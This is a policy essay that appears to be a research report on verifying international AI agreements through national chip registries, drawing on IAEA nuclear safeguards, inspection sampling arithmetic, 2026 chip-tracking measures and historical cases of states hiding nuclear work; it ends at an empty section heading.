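# Whether AI Verification Should Rest on National Accounting

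## What an AI agreement would verify, and who could do the counting

An international agreement on AI development would be a treaty or looser pact in which governments promise to limit, slow or supervise the building of the most powerful AI systems. They might cap the size of training runs (the long computations that turn data into a working model) or require developers to test a model before releasing it. Verification is how each government checks that the others keep their promises, and without it there may be no agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but neither dares to go first. They also note that new ways of checking missiles, late in the Cold War, helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

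As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits the computing power used for AI. The closest thing is a dialogue that the United States and China set up in September "to exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 20 November, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump announced that the two leaders would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The commitments with dates are domestic. Six American companies have told the White House that they will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will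 hire an outside auditor, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies made these pledges to their own government, and the pledges give China nothing to verify.

### Why the checking starts with chips

Most proposals for verification concentrate on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised AI chips in data centres. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI, and send them abroad in seconds. *Verification of Frontier AI*, from the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, sets out the case for focusing on compute. Developers need it, and the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters take up space and power,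 so outsiders have a chance of noticing them. A government can withhold chips from a buyer, which it cannot do with a published algorithm. Chips can also serve as a unit of measurement, because engineers know how fast each chip model runs.

How many chips a verifier has to watch depends on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which specify a ceiling on total training compute. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest ceiling in about twelve days, while 100,000 would need almost four months to reach the highest. Real runs take longer because no cluster works at its peak throughout,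 but the gap between the two cases remains. Inspectors could therefore confine themselves to very large clusters under the loosest ceiling, but would have to monitor installations of a thousand chips or so under the strictest.

Compute is only a proxy for what governments worry about. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed limit becomes less effective over time and the parties would have to keep lowering it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that even perfect proof that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations would not show whether the rule was the right one. The paper covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, the scale at which compute works best as a proxy.

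The last reason for choosing chips is that few firms can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. That figure is rounded and a little old, but Koopmanschap and Barten gave a similar account in 2026. They report that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (the processors themselves) and dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier who could watch these few companies would know how many frontier chips are made each year and could follow each one from the factory to its buyer.

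None of these firms is Chinese, however, and China is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His government restricts China's chip purchases, so he has an interest in that estimate. If he is wrong, counting at TSMC will cover a shrinking share of the chips that matter.

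The narrow supply chain is also a reason to track chips first and treat the buildings that hold them as secondary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) supports this choice on the grounds that covert data centres may be hard to find, many data centres have nothing to do with AI, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. If sites with some 5,000 chips each can work together on a forbidden run, an inspector who looks only for one giant building will miss it.

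### Where the chips are, what they do, and whether there are more

Verification normally begins with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds, where it is and what it is used for. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if nothing that should be listed is missing. A government can therefore cheat by diversion (moving declared chips to a forbidden or unknown use) or by keeping undeclared capacity (chips or data centres it should have declared but did not). To rule out both, a verifier has to answer three questions.

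Scher and Thiergart describe two steps for tracking the location of declared chips. Inspectors first establish where each chip is on a starting date, either by checking the owner's report or by recording the chip as it leaves the factory. They then have to make sure that it stays there or that they learn when it moves. They can do this with cameras in the data hall or signals from the chip.

Most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones, so knowing where a chip is doesn't tell inspectors how it is being used. One method for finding out is compute accounting, which means measuring how much computation a cluster performed and checking that the declared uses explain it. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to national accounting, which is verification that starts from what a government's own registry reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre declares 10,000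 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors can confirm jobs that account for 7 million, the 200,000 unexplained chip-hours are enough at peak speed for about 7 × 10²³ operations. If the agreement caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations, that is less than a thousandth of a forbidden run, too little to worry about. But if the cap is 10²⁴, it is about 70% of one, and a second month with the same gap would provide the rest.

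Examining declared sites, however carefully, cannot reveal whether undeclared chips exist elsewhere, so the verifier is left trying to prove a negative. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish unexplained activity in known data centres from hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of hidden chips. Public figures give an idea of how many chips could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further research. A chip missing from public records is not necessarily being hidden by a state,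 and intelligence agencies may know much more than Epoch does.

The three answers depend on one another. If inspectors record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored site, hidden stocks can no longer grow, and inspectors need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if this search fails, the agreement covers only the compute its parties choose to show.

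### Who could supply the answers

A government could run a national registry, which is a record of the AI chips in its territory, their owners and their locations. Chip makers, importers and data-centre operators would file the entries, customs officers and regulators would check them, and the government would send the result to the other parties as its declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches something similar for training runs. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the compute would check for that notification before granting access. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, but their study is technical and leaves open who would run the system.

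Under direct international monitoring, an international or rival body could do the counting and observing instead, taking its data from sites and suppliers rather than from a government's books. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI, describes the simplest version in its *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, examine them for tampering and put up cameras. MIRI suggests following the pattern of the START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites. Governments can also observe other states without their consent, as they already do with national technical means, which are their own intelligence tools such as satellites.

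The evidence could also come from the chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to a chip that reports, proves or limits the chip's location or use. To check location, servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is near the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so the verifier knows which chip answered. Engineers call a device's signed statement about its identity, state or activity an attestation. Manufacturers could build the function into new chips, or technicians could attach a second processor to chips already in service.

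Nuclear inspectors have worked from national accounts for decades. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty runs a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), the national body, rules and records it uses to track its nuclear material and report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency applies safeguards, the inspections and checks it uses to test whether the material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors compare the state's reports with the records at each plant and measure samples of the material. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to detect tampering with material they have already checked.

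Copying this for AI is difficult because the state that reports may be the violator. A company that cheats without its government's knowledge must deceive both the national regulator and the foreign inspectors. When the government itself is cheating, the regulator can help by leaving a data centre off the register, instructing the operator what to tell inspectors and punishing anyone who talks. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is what much of the argument over national accounting is about.

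### Four tests

Registries, inspectorates and chip controls each have their defenders, and four tests make it possible to compare them.

An approach catches a cheating state if it would expose a government that is determined to hide a violation and has the money and secret services to try. This test assumes the kind of adversary that Scher and Thiergart treat as the main threat, a well-resourced state. The approach has to reveal both diversion and undeclared capacity early enough for the other parties to respond. A refusal to admit inspectors is also informative. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could presume a violation in that case, as they do in nuclear matters.

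Verification would require money for inspectors, equipment and new chips, and years to develop a method. The checks could also reduce permitted work, for instance when a chip has to run more slowly or a data centre has to stop for an inspection.

Sovereignty concerns whether an approach puts foreigners in a country's buildings or foreign-designed devices on its computers, and what they could learn there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is sharpest where a basic fact, such as a cluster's location or size, would reveal something strategic. Arms controllers reduce this conflict through managed access, which lets inspectors check a particular point while unrelated secrets stay covered.

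Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a measure is a narrower question, and the answer can change more easily. A government may accept deep intrusion if its rival does too, or reject a light measure because the rival designed it. The signs in late 2026 are mixed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump has talked of guardrails, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chips are also in dispute. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

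## National registries and how inspectors check them

Nuclear safeguards are the fullest working example of national accounting, and their rules are public. The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, is the template for the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude. It specifies who counts the nuclear material, how often, and what the agency may check, in enough detail to judge whether each step would work for chips.

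### How the nuclear accounts work

A state that signs first sets up its own accounting system and divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas. In each area, the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves, and can establish what is inside when necessary. Most plants form a single area, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), while large and complicated ones often need several. The state also sends the agency a description of each plant's location, capacity, layout and measuring procedures, which the two sides use to choose the "strategic points" where inspectors will work.

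The state begins with an initial report listing all the nuclear material it must account for, as of the end of the month in which the agreement took effect. It has thirty days to send the report. The agency uses it to compile a national inventory, which inspectors then check. At this stage, they may visit any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is material. Where they look therefore depends heavily on what the state has reported.

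From then on the state files inventory change reports. It has thirty days from the end of each month to report that month's imports, exports, shipments between areas, production in reactors, losses and discards. Each entry identifies the batch, the date and, where applicable, the areas that sent and received the material. Operators keep the underlying records for at least five years. Twice a year the agency sends the state its own version of the account.

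Written records become inaccurate over time, so each operator periodically takes a physical inventory, measuring or counting what is actually there. The state reports the result within thirty days and compares it with the figure in the books.

Inspectors then test the state's work with independent measurements. They watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates and check the instruments, and they can arrange to use instruments of their own. On routine visits they have access only to the strategic points and the records. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and at least a week's notice elsewhere, but they may make some routine visits unannounced. The state can object to a particular inspector and send officials to accompany the others. If the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection beyond the usual points. A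 later agreement, the Additional Protocol, widened the agency's access in states that accept it.

Three paragraphs of the model agreement govern how far the agency relies on the state. Paragraph 7 requires the agency to verify the findings of the state's system, partly through independent measurements and observations. Paragraph 31 requires it to make full use of that system and avoid unnecessary duplication. These requirements are in tension, and paragraph 81(b) helps balance them by letting the intensity of routine inspection depend on the quality of the state's system. The agency considers how promptly reports arrive, how well they agree with its own measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and how independent the plant operators are of the officials who keep the accounts. Other paragraphs cap the inspection time for each plant.

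### Whom a state system is meant to catch

In November 1973 the IAEA brought a group of experts to Tokyo to work out what a state system must contain. The agency's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material* records their conclusion that such a system exists to stop "operators, individuals or groups" inside the country from putting nuclear material to uses that the state has not authorised. That list does not include the government. The experts gave the state system the domestic job of policing people such as a plant manager who sells uranium or an employee who steals it, and left the agency to deal with cheating by the government.

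National systems do this domestic job at two levels. Under level I assurance, the state checks that operators can account for and control their material, and in some cases also periodically tests their performance. Under level II assurance, the state continuously verifies that the accounting and control have been effective. When the IAEA described state systems in the 1970s, most provided only level I. Level II is so similar to the agency's work that the two sets of inspectors need special arrangements to avoid interfering with each other. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, already covered a group of states with a single system.

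A state that reaches level II gets lighter international inspection in return. The IAEA's board accepted that in such a state the agency could verify physical inventories less often and aim to detect only larger losses. If the state's work falls short, the agency can increase its inspection effort, up to the level it applies in level I states. But the IAEA admitted that nobody had quantified how much a stricter state system improves the agency's own conclusions.

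Even at level II, only the agency has the duty to detect diversion, and that duty "cannot be transferred". The Tokyo finding explains why. The agency exists to tell other governments whether a government has kept its promise. If it left that conclusion to the government being inspected, the others would only be getting the same promise again. The agency can use the state's figures to decide where to look and how much to measure, but it has to base its conclusion on its own evidence.

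For AI chips, a level I regulator would confirm that each cloud company has a working inventory system and would review its paperwork. A level II regulator would send its own staff into the data halls to count the chips. Level II is much more useful to a foreign inspectorate, provided the regulator is separate from the company. The IAEA warned in the 1970s that a state running its own plant must clearly separate the people who operate the plant from the people who keep its accounts. State-owned telecommunications companies run many large Chinese data centres, and any country's armed forces might run their own, so this separation would matter from the start.

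### The balance, in kilograms and in chips

The central calculation in nuclear accounting is a subtraction:

Unaccounted = opening inventory + receipts − removals − closing inventory

The first three terms on the right give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The last is the amount the operator measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fuel plant starts a year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. The book inventory is then 520 kilograms. If the operator measures 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency's formal conclusion for each balance area is this difference and its margin of error.

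The margin matters because a plant that handles powders and liquids rarely finds exactly as much material as its books predict. Scales are imperfect, and material sticks to pipes. Sometimes the operator even finds more than the books predict. The IAEA reckoned that a state system could not set its detection target below twice the expected measurement error. It put the amount needed for a nuclear explosive at up to 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At a very large plant, ordinary error can approach those amounts, and the remedies are to take inventory more often or to divide the plant into smaller areas.

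Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole numbers and each carries a serial number. A data centre that opens the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and sends away 1,500 should hold 23,500. If inspectors count 23,480, instrument error cannot explain the missing 20. Any discrepancy means a clerical mistake, a theft or a diversion, and the inspector can ask for each missing chip by serial number. Safeguards already work this way at nuclear reactors, where inspectors count identifiable items and the IAEA saw no need for states to report measurement uncertainty. A data centre is more like a reactor than like a reprocessing plant, where nuclear material accounting is hardest.

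A balanced total is weak evidence by itself, because an owner could replace a hundred new processors with a hundred old ones and report the same number. The accounts therefore have to balance for every serial number and record each chip's model.

Most of the difficulty comes from removals, because chips leave service for many legitimate reasons. A failed chip kept in a storeroom should stay in the closing inventory, since someone might repair it. When a data centre returns a chip under warranty, it should record a removal and the manufacturer should record a receipt. The replacement is recorded under a new number. When an owner resells a chip, the seller and the buyer should both report the sale so that the regulator can compare the two entries. Nuclear accountants do the same with shipments and call any disagreement a shipper/receiver difference. If the buyer is abroad, the two governments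 can check their entries for the chip against each other.

Scrapping needs the strictest rule because it is the only removal with no recipient to confirm it. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards on discarded material end only when the agency determines that it has become unusable or practicably irrecoverable. The equivalent for chips would be to keep each one in the registry until an inspector has watched its destruction or collected the remains. Otherwise a government could report working chips as failed and hide them. If it declared 100,000 chips and claimed that 3% of them failed each year (again an invented rate), it could hide 3,000 working chips a year and its accounts would still balance.

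### How many chips an inspector has to see

Nobody needs to look at all 100,000. Suppose that 1,000 of them have gone. The inspector draws serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see each chip. Every draw has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that 299 draws all do so is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. For a declared stock of N chips with M missing, and a desired chance of detection p, the number of checks is

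n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

The formula assumes independent draws, and an inspector who never checks the same chip twice has a slightly better chance of detecting missing chips. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so 299 checks would work equally well for a million declared chips with 10,000 missing.

Smaller diversions are much harder to find. If 100 of the 100,000 chips are missing, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence, and if only ten are missing, about 26,000. Whether that matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Ten H100s would need more than three years at peak speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest of the proposed limits, so an inspector can ignore them. A hundred would need a little under four months. Under the highest proposed limit, 10²⁷, a thousand chips would need over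 thirty years, so a few hundred checks are enough.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) derives a fuller version of the formula for the related task of finding at least one chip that took part in a forbidden training run. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check about 24,300 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 3 × 10²³ operations) within thirty days. For a run about 400 times larger, they would need to check only 60 a year, because a larger run has to use more of the chips.

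Shavit also points out that a government could have several companies each lend a few chips to a single run, so that only a small share of any one company's stock is diverted. He proposes treating all owners as one pool. Inspectors checking a national registry should therefore sample chips from the country's whole list instead of clearing one company at a time. They must also keep their selection secret until shortly before the visit, or the government could temporarily return a diverted chip for the inspection.

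This arithmetic covers only chips on the register. If the same government leaves its 1,000 secret chips off from the beginning, it declares 99,000 and all of them are present. M is then zero, and an inspector who examined every declared chip would find nothing wrong. The formula doesn't include unlisted chips, so the result is the same however many there are. Random checks test whether a declaration is correct, but inspectors need evidence from outside the register, such as the factory's production records, to test whether it is complete.

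### Registries that researchers have proposed

Shavit's design needs a list of chip owners because a random sample means little if someone can keep chips out of the pool. His inspector reads the serial number burned into each chip and compares it with the one requested. A match confirms that this is the right chip and that the owner has not secretly resold it. The inspector then examines the chip for tampering and reads the traces of past training runs stored by its built-in software. An owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

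Under Shavit's scheme, countries that produce chips would register and monitor them from the few factories where they are made, so they would not have to rely on buyers' own counts. That makes his register stronger than a purely national one, at least for chips whose makers cooperate. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in customers' hands, that many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

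Scher and Thiergart describe a system closer to the nuclear one. Data-centre operators would register their chips and where they are kept with a central regulator, and update the entry whenever they sold one. Each country would report its data centres, and inspectors would visit them to look for a random sample of the registered chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible and think governments could have it working within a year, much sooner than most of the chip-based methods in their report.

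New chips are easier to track than existing ones, since fewer than twenty fabrication plants make the most advanced chips. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, they knew of no central tracking of existing chips, only uncertain public estimates. They suggest combining new laws with the sales records of the few manufacturers, and perhaps requiring owners to house their chips in a small number of supervised buildings. Companies would still own their chips.

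Another proposal, the *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, would give the job to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Manufacturers would register high-end chips, and owners would report transfers. The report also considers extending American export rules so that the US could track ownership abroad. The US alone would run this registry, and other governments would not submit accounts of their own, so China would be unlikely to accept an American list of chips in China as its own declaration.

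### What governments record in 2026

The United States was closer to having a domestic register in 2023 than it is now. An executive order that Joe Biden signed that October told companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any AI cluster above an interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so most data centres would have fallen below it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and American policy has since concentrated on chips that leave the country.

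The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. As introduced in the US Congress in 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips be able to verify their location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that Commerce could monitor the chips after export and collect data from exporters. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, describes a power to record each covered chip's current location and end user, which would be a registry, though only of exported chips.

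The proposed verification method has changed from draft to draft. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic on-site audits or inventories, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or timed signals from a trusted server. In June 2026, Michigan congressman Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed starting with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. By early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill and require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the bill. If it does, the US government may soon know more about American chips abroad than about those at home.

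Licensing files are a poor substitute for a register. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the approved chips had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 model. A count based on licences would therefore have included hundreds of thousands of chips in China that were not there. The Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November will produce more such files. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that it requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence just to use chips it already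 has for that purpose.

The closest thing to a working location register is run by a company, Nvidia. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects information about the chips in customers' data centres, including their locations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software was voluntary for most users until Nvidia began to require it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that the American government can audit them. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software now covers just over 100,000 processors. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count.

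American states regulate AI developers but not chips. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an inventory of hardware.

The European Union's AI Act also starts from models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer also documents the computing resources used. The Commission therefore learns about a large training run after it happens or shortly before, but not which chips were used or what other chips their owner has. A separate European energy rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power demand and their energy and water use each year. The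 resulting list of buildings would help an inspector choose where to go, but operators do not have to list AI chips by serial number.

People sometimes mistake two kinds of Chinese record for a chip register. The first is the filings that companies make on algorithms and public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Shavit mentions the earliest part of this system, the registry for recommendation algorithms, as an early example of a state tracking AI. The filings describe software and the firms that offer it. The second comes from platforms that national and local authorities are building to connect data centres and match customers with spare computing power. The industry ministry announced in 2025 that it would give public computing resources standard identifiers. These platforms could grow into a chip register more easily than anything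 in Washington, because they already involve the state in cataloguing computing capacity. At present they cover capacity offered to the public, so there is no reason for them to list chips that a company keeps for itself or that the army holds. Chinese agencies may know far more than they publish, but inspectors can only check records that China has declared.

None of these systems lists all the AI chips in a country with their owners and locations. Each government has some of this information, but the United States and China would both have to compile an initial report almost from scratch.

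### Why a government might still be the right bookkeeper

The best argument for national accounting is that governments have legal power. A government can make registration a condition of running a data centre, demand records, search a warehouse, seize chips and imprison people. Foreign inspectors can do none of this. Under INFCIRC/153, nuclear inspectors may not operate equipment or instruct a plant's staff, and must ask the operator to do whatever they need. An international body that tried to do the accounting itself would depend on someone with authority over the owners whenever one of them refused to cooperate.

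A government also knows its own territory. Its customs officers see imports, its tax office sees depreciation claims, and its grid companies receive applications for 50-megawatt connections. Local investigators can find out that three shell companies have the same director. A foreign inspector would need years to learn as much.

These advantages matter most against private violators, the people the Tokyo experts had in mind. Smuggling is profitable, and a company may divert chips against its government's wishes. The government then has good reason to catch it, and each private violation the national regulator handles leaves international inspectors more time to check the government itself. National accounting also makes the government responsible for the chips it reports. The IAEA insists that a state may delegate its accounting to companies or agencies but remains answerable for its commitments.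 By the same rule, a government that has signed for 100,000 chips would have to answer for any that went missing, even if a cloud company held them.

If a government intends to cheat, the same powers don't protect the other side, which can rely only on what inspectors check for themselves. Much also depends on whether the regulator can stand up to the industry. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the dealings with Megaspeed, saying his company "counted every one" of its processors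 there. In November, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang after he had resigned in a scandal. Under a rule like paragraph 81(b), inspectors would want to know how freely Commerce could contradict a company that supplies its location data and has the president's support.

Small administrations pose a different problem because they may be honest but unable to keep proper accounts. The IAEA has long offered a "small quantities protocol" to states with little or no nuclear material. The limits include one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The original 1970s text suspended most of the ordinary procedures, including the initial report, so the agency had no list to check and largely had to trust that the quantities were small. In 2005 its board restored the initial report and the right to inspect, but each state had to accept the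 change, and some were slow to do so.

An AI agreement would face the same temptation to excuse countries with few chips. The American government has considered something similar for exports. According to Fudan University, a draft licensing framework that leaked in March 2026 put purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 processors in its lightest tier. Officials later withdrew the draft. But small stocks add up. A violator with 900 H100s in each of ten exempt countries would have 9,000, enough at peak speed to reach 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half. A real run spread over ten countries would be slower, but the exemption would still hide it.

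A small state can also acquire a large data centre much faster than it can train officials to inspect one. Tom's Hardware reports that 68.4 megawatts of capacity passed to another customer when Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract in April. That one tenant's capacity could power something like 45,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. In the 1970s several governments asked the IAEA for help in setting up their state systems, and it published guidelines and advised them during negotiations. An AI inspectorate would have to provide the same help, and do more of the counting itself where a register stayed weak.

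## How a government can hide chips, and how it might be caught

Training and money can fix poor record-keeping, but they can't stop a government that keeps good records from falsifying them. Such a government has five main ways to cheat, and inspectors who compare the register with the chips in the data halls would catch only some of them.

### What checking the register would reveal

The simplest way to hide chips is to leave them out of the first declaration. Random checks cannot find chips that were never declared, and if the government reports honestly from then on, its accounts will balance every year. Only outside evidence, such as a manufacturer's record that it shipped a particular chip to a buyer in that country, could contradict the declaration.

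The government could also take chips off the list later by reporting that their owners had scrapped or exported them. Checking the register works better here, provided that inspectors see the remains of scrapped chips and match exports against import entries abroad. They can also compare failure rates. If one state reports that 9% of its H100s failed in a year while operators elsewhere lose 3% of the same model (both figures invented), inspectors would have reason to investigate. Matching exports to imports fails when the supposed buyer is in a country outside the agreement, or in a friendly one whose government will confirm receiving chips that never arrived.

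A government might also move declared chips out of the data hall for a few weeks and return them before the next visit. The longer the chips are away, the more likely inspectors are to notice. A run at the highest proposed ceiling would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost four months, which monthly inspections would be very unlikely to miss. At the lowest ceiling, 1,000 chips would need only about twelve days at peak speed. A monthly surprise visit on a random day has roughly a 40% chance of falling within those twelve days, and the inspectors would still have to ask for one of the missing chips.

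A data centre can also hold exactly the chips it declares and use them for a forbidden training run that its operator describes as weather modelling. Checking the register would not reveal this. Detecting it takes compute accounting and probably on-site instruments.

Finally, the government can build a data centre that it never declares. Checking the register will not reveal the building, but it may make the building harder to fill with chips. Those chips must have been left out of the first declaration, falsely removed from the register, smuggled in or made domestically.

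Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. By that reasoning, raising the odds of finding a missing declared chip from 95% to 99% adds almost nothing if a government can still run a secret data centre. But they add that small violations using several methods can add up to a large one. A government might combine a few thousand unlisted chips with a few weeks of misreported use at a declared site.

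### Three states that hid nuclear work

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They were there as late as November 1990 and reported no diversion of nuclear material. Meanwhile Iraq employed thousands of people on a nuclear weapons programme it had not reported. It built enrichment plants at undeclared sites and did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors entered.

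Defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. An Iraqi engineer who had fled told American officials about huge electromagnets for separating uranium, and in June inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying such equipment away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in July. Its plants were meant to produce much more, but by then it had made a few hundred grams of low-enriched uranium and about five grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb would need.

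National intelligence had also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list contained two, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

Iraq had also planned to cheat on the material it did declare. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract the highly enriched uranium, perhaps enough for one bomb, from its inspected reactor fuel before the inspectors' next count. The war interrupted the effort, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan.

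North Korea was caught because its own declaration did not fit the physical evidence. In its initial report, in May 1992, it listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so laboratories can use the ratio of the two to date the separation. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium that North Korea presented did not match the waste it said was from the same operation.

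American satellite photographs suggested that two undeclared sites at the same complex held more waste, which could have shown how much plutonium there was. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never learned the true quantity, which American intelligence estimated was enough for one or two bombs. But they had shown that North Korea's report was false, and in April the IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

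South Korea came forward itself, under some pressure. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004 and required it to report research that the older rules had not covered. That August it disclosed that scientists at its atomic energy institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of 10%, and as much as 77% in places. It later acknowledged earlier work, including separating about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and producing about 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. IAEA samples from the late 1990s had already raised questions about plutonium, and South Korea had turned down a request to visit the laser laboratory. The IAEA's board expressed "serious concern" in November 2004 but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

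Iran also had not declared its enrichment plant at Natanz when an exile group revealed it in 2002. Syria had not declared the building that Israel bombed in 2007, which the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor.

### How the IAEA repaired its system

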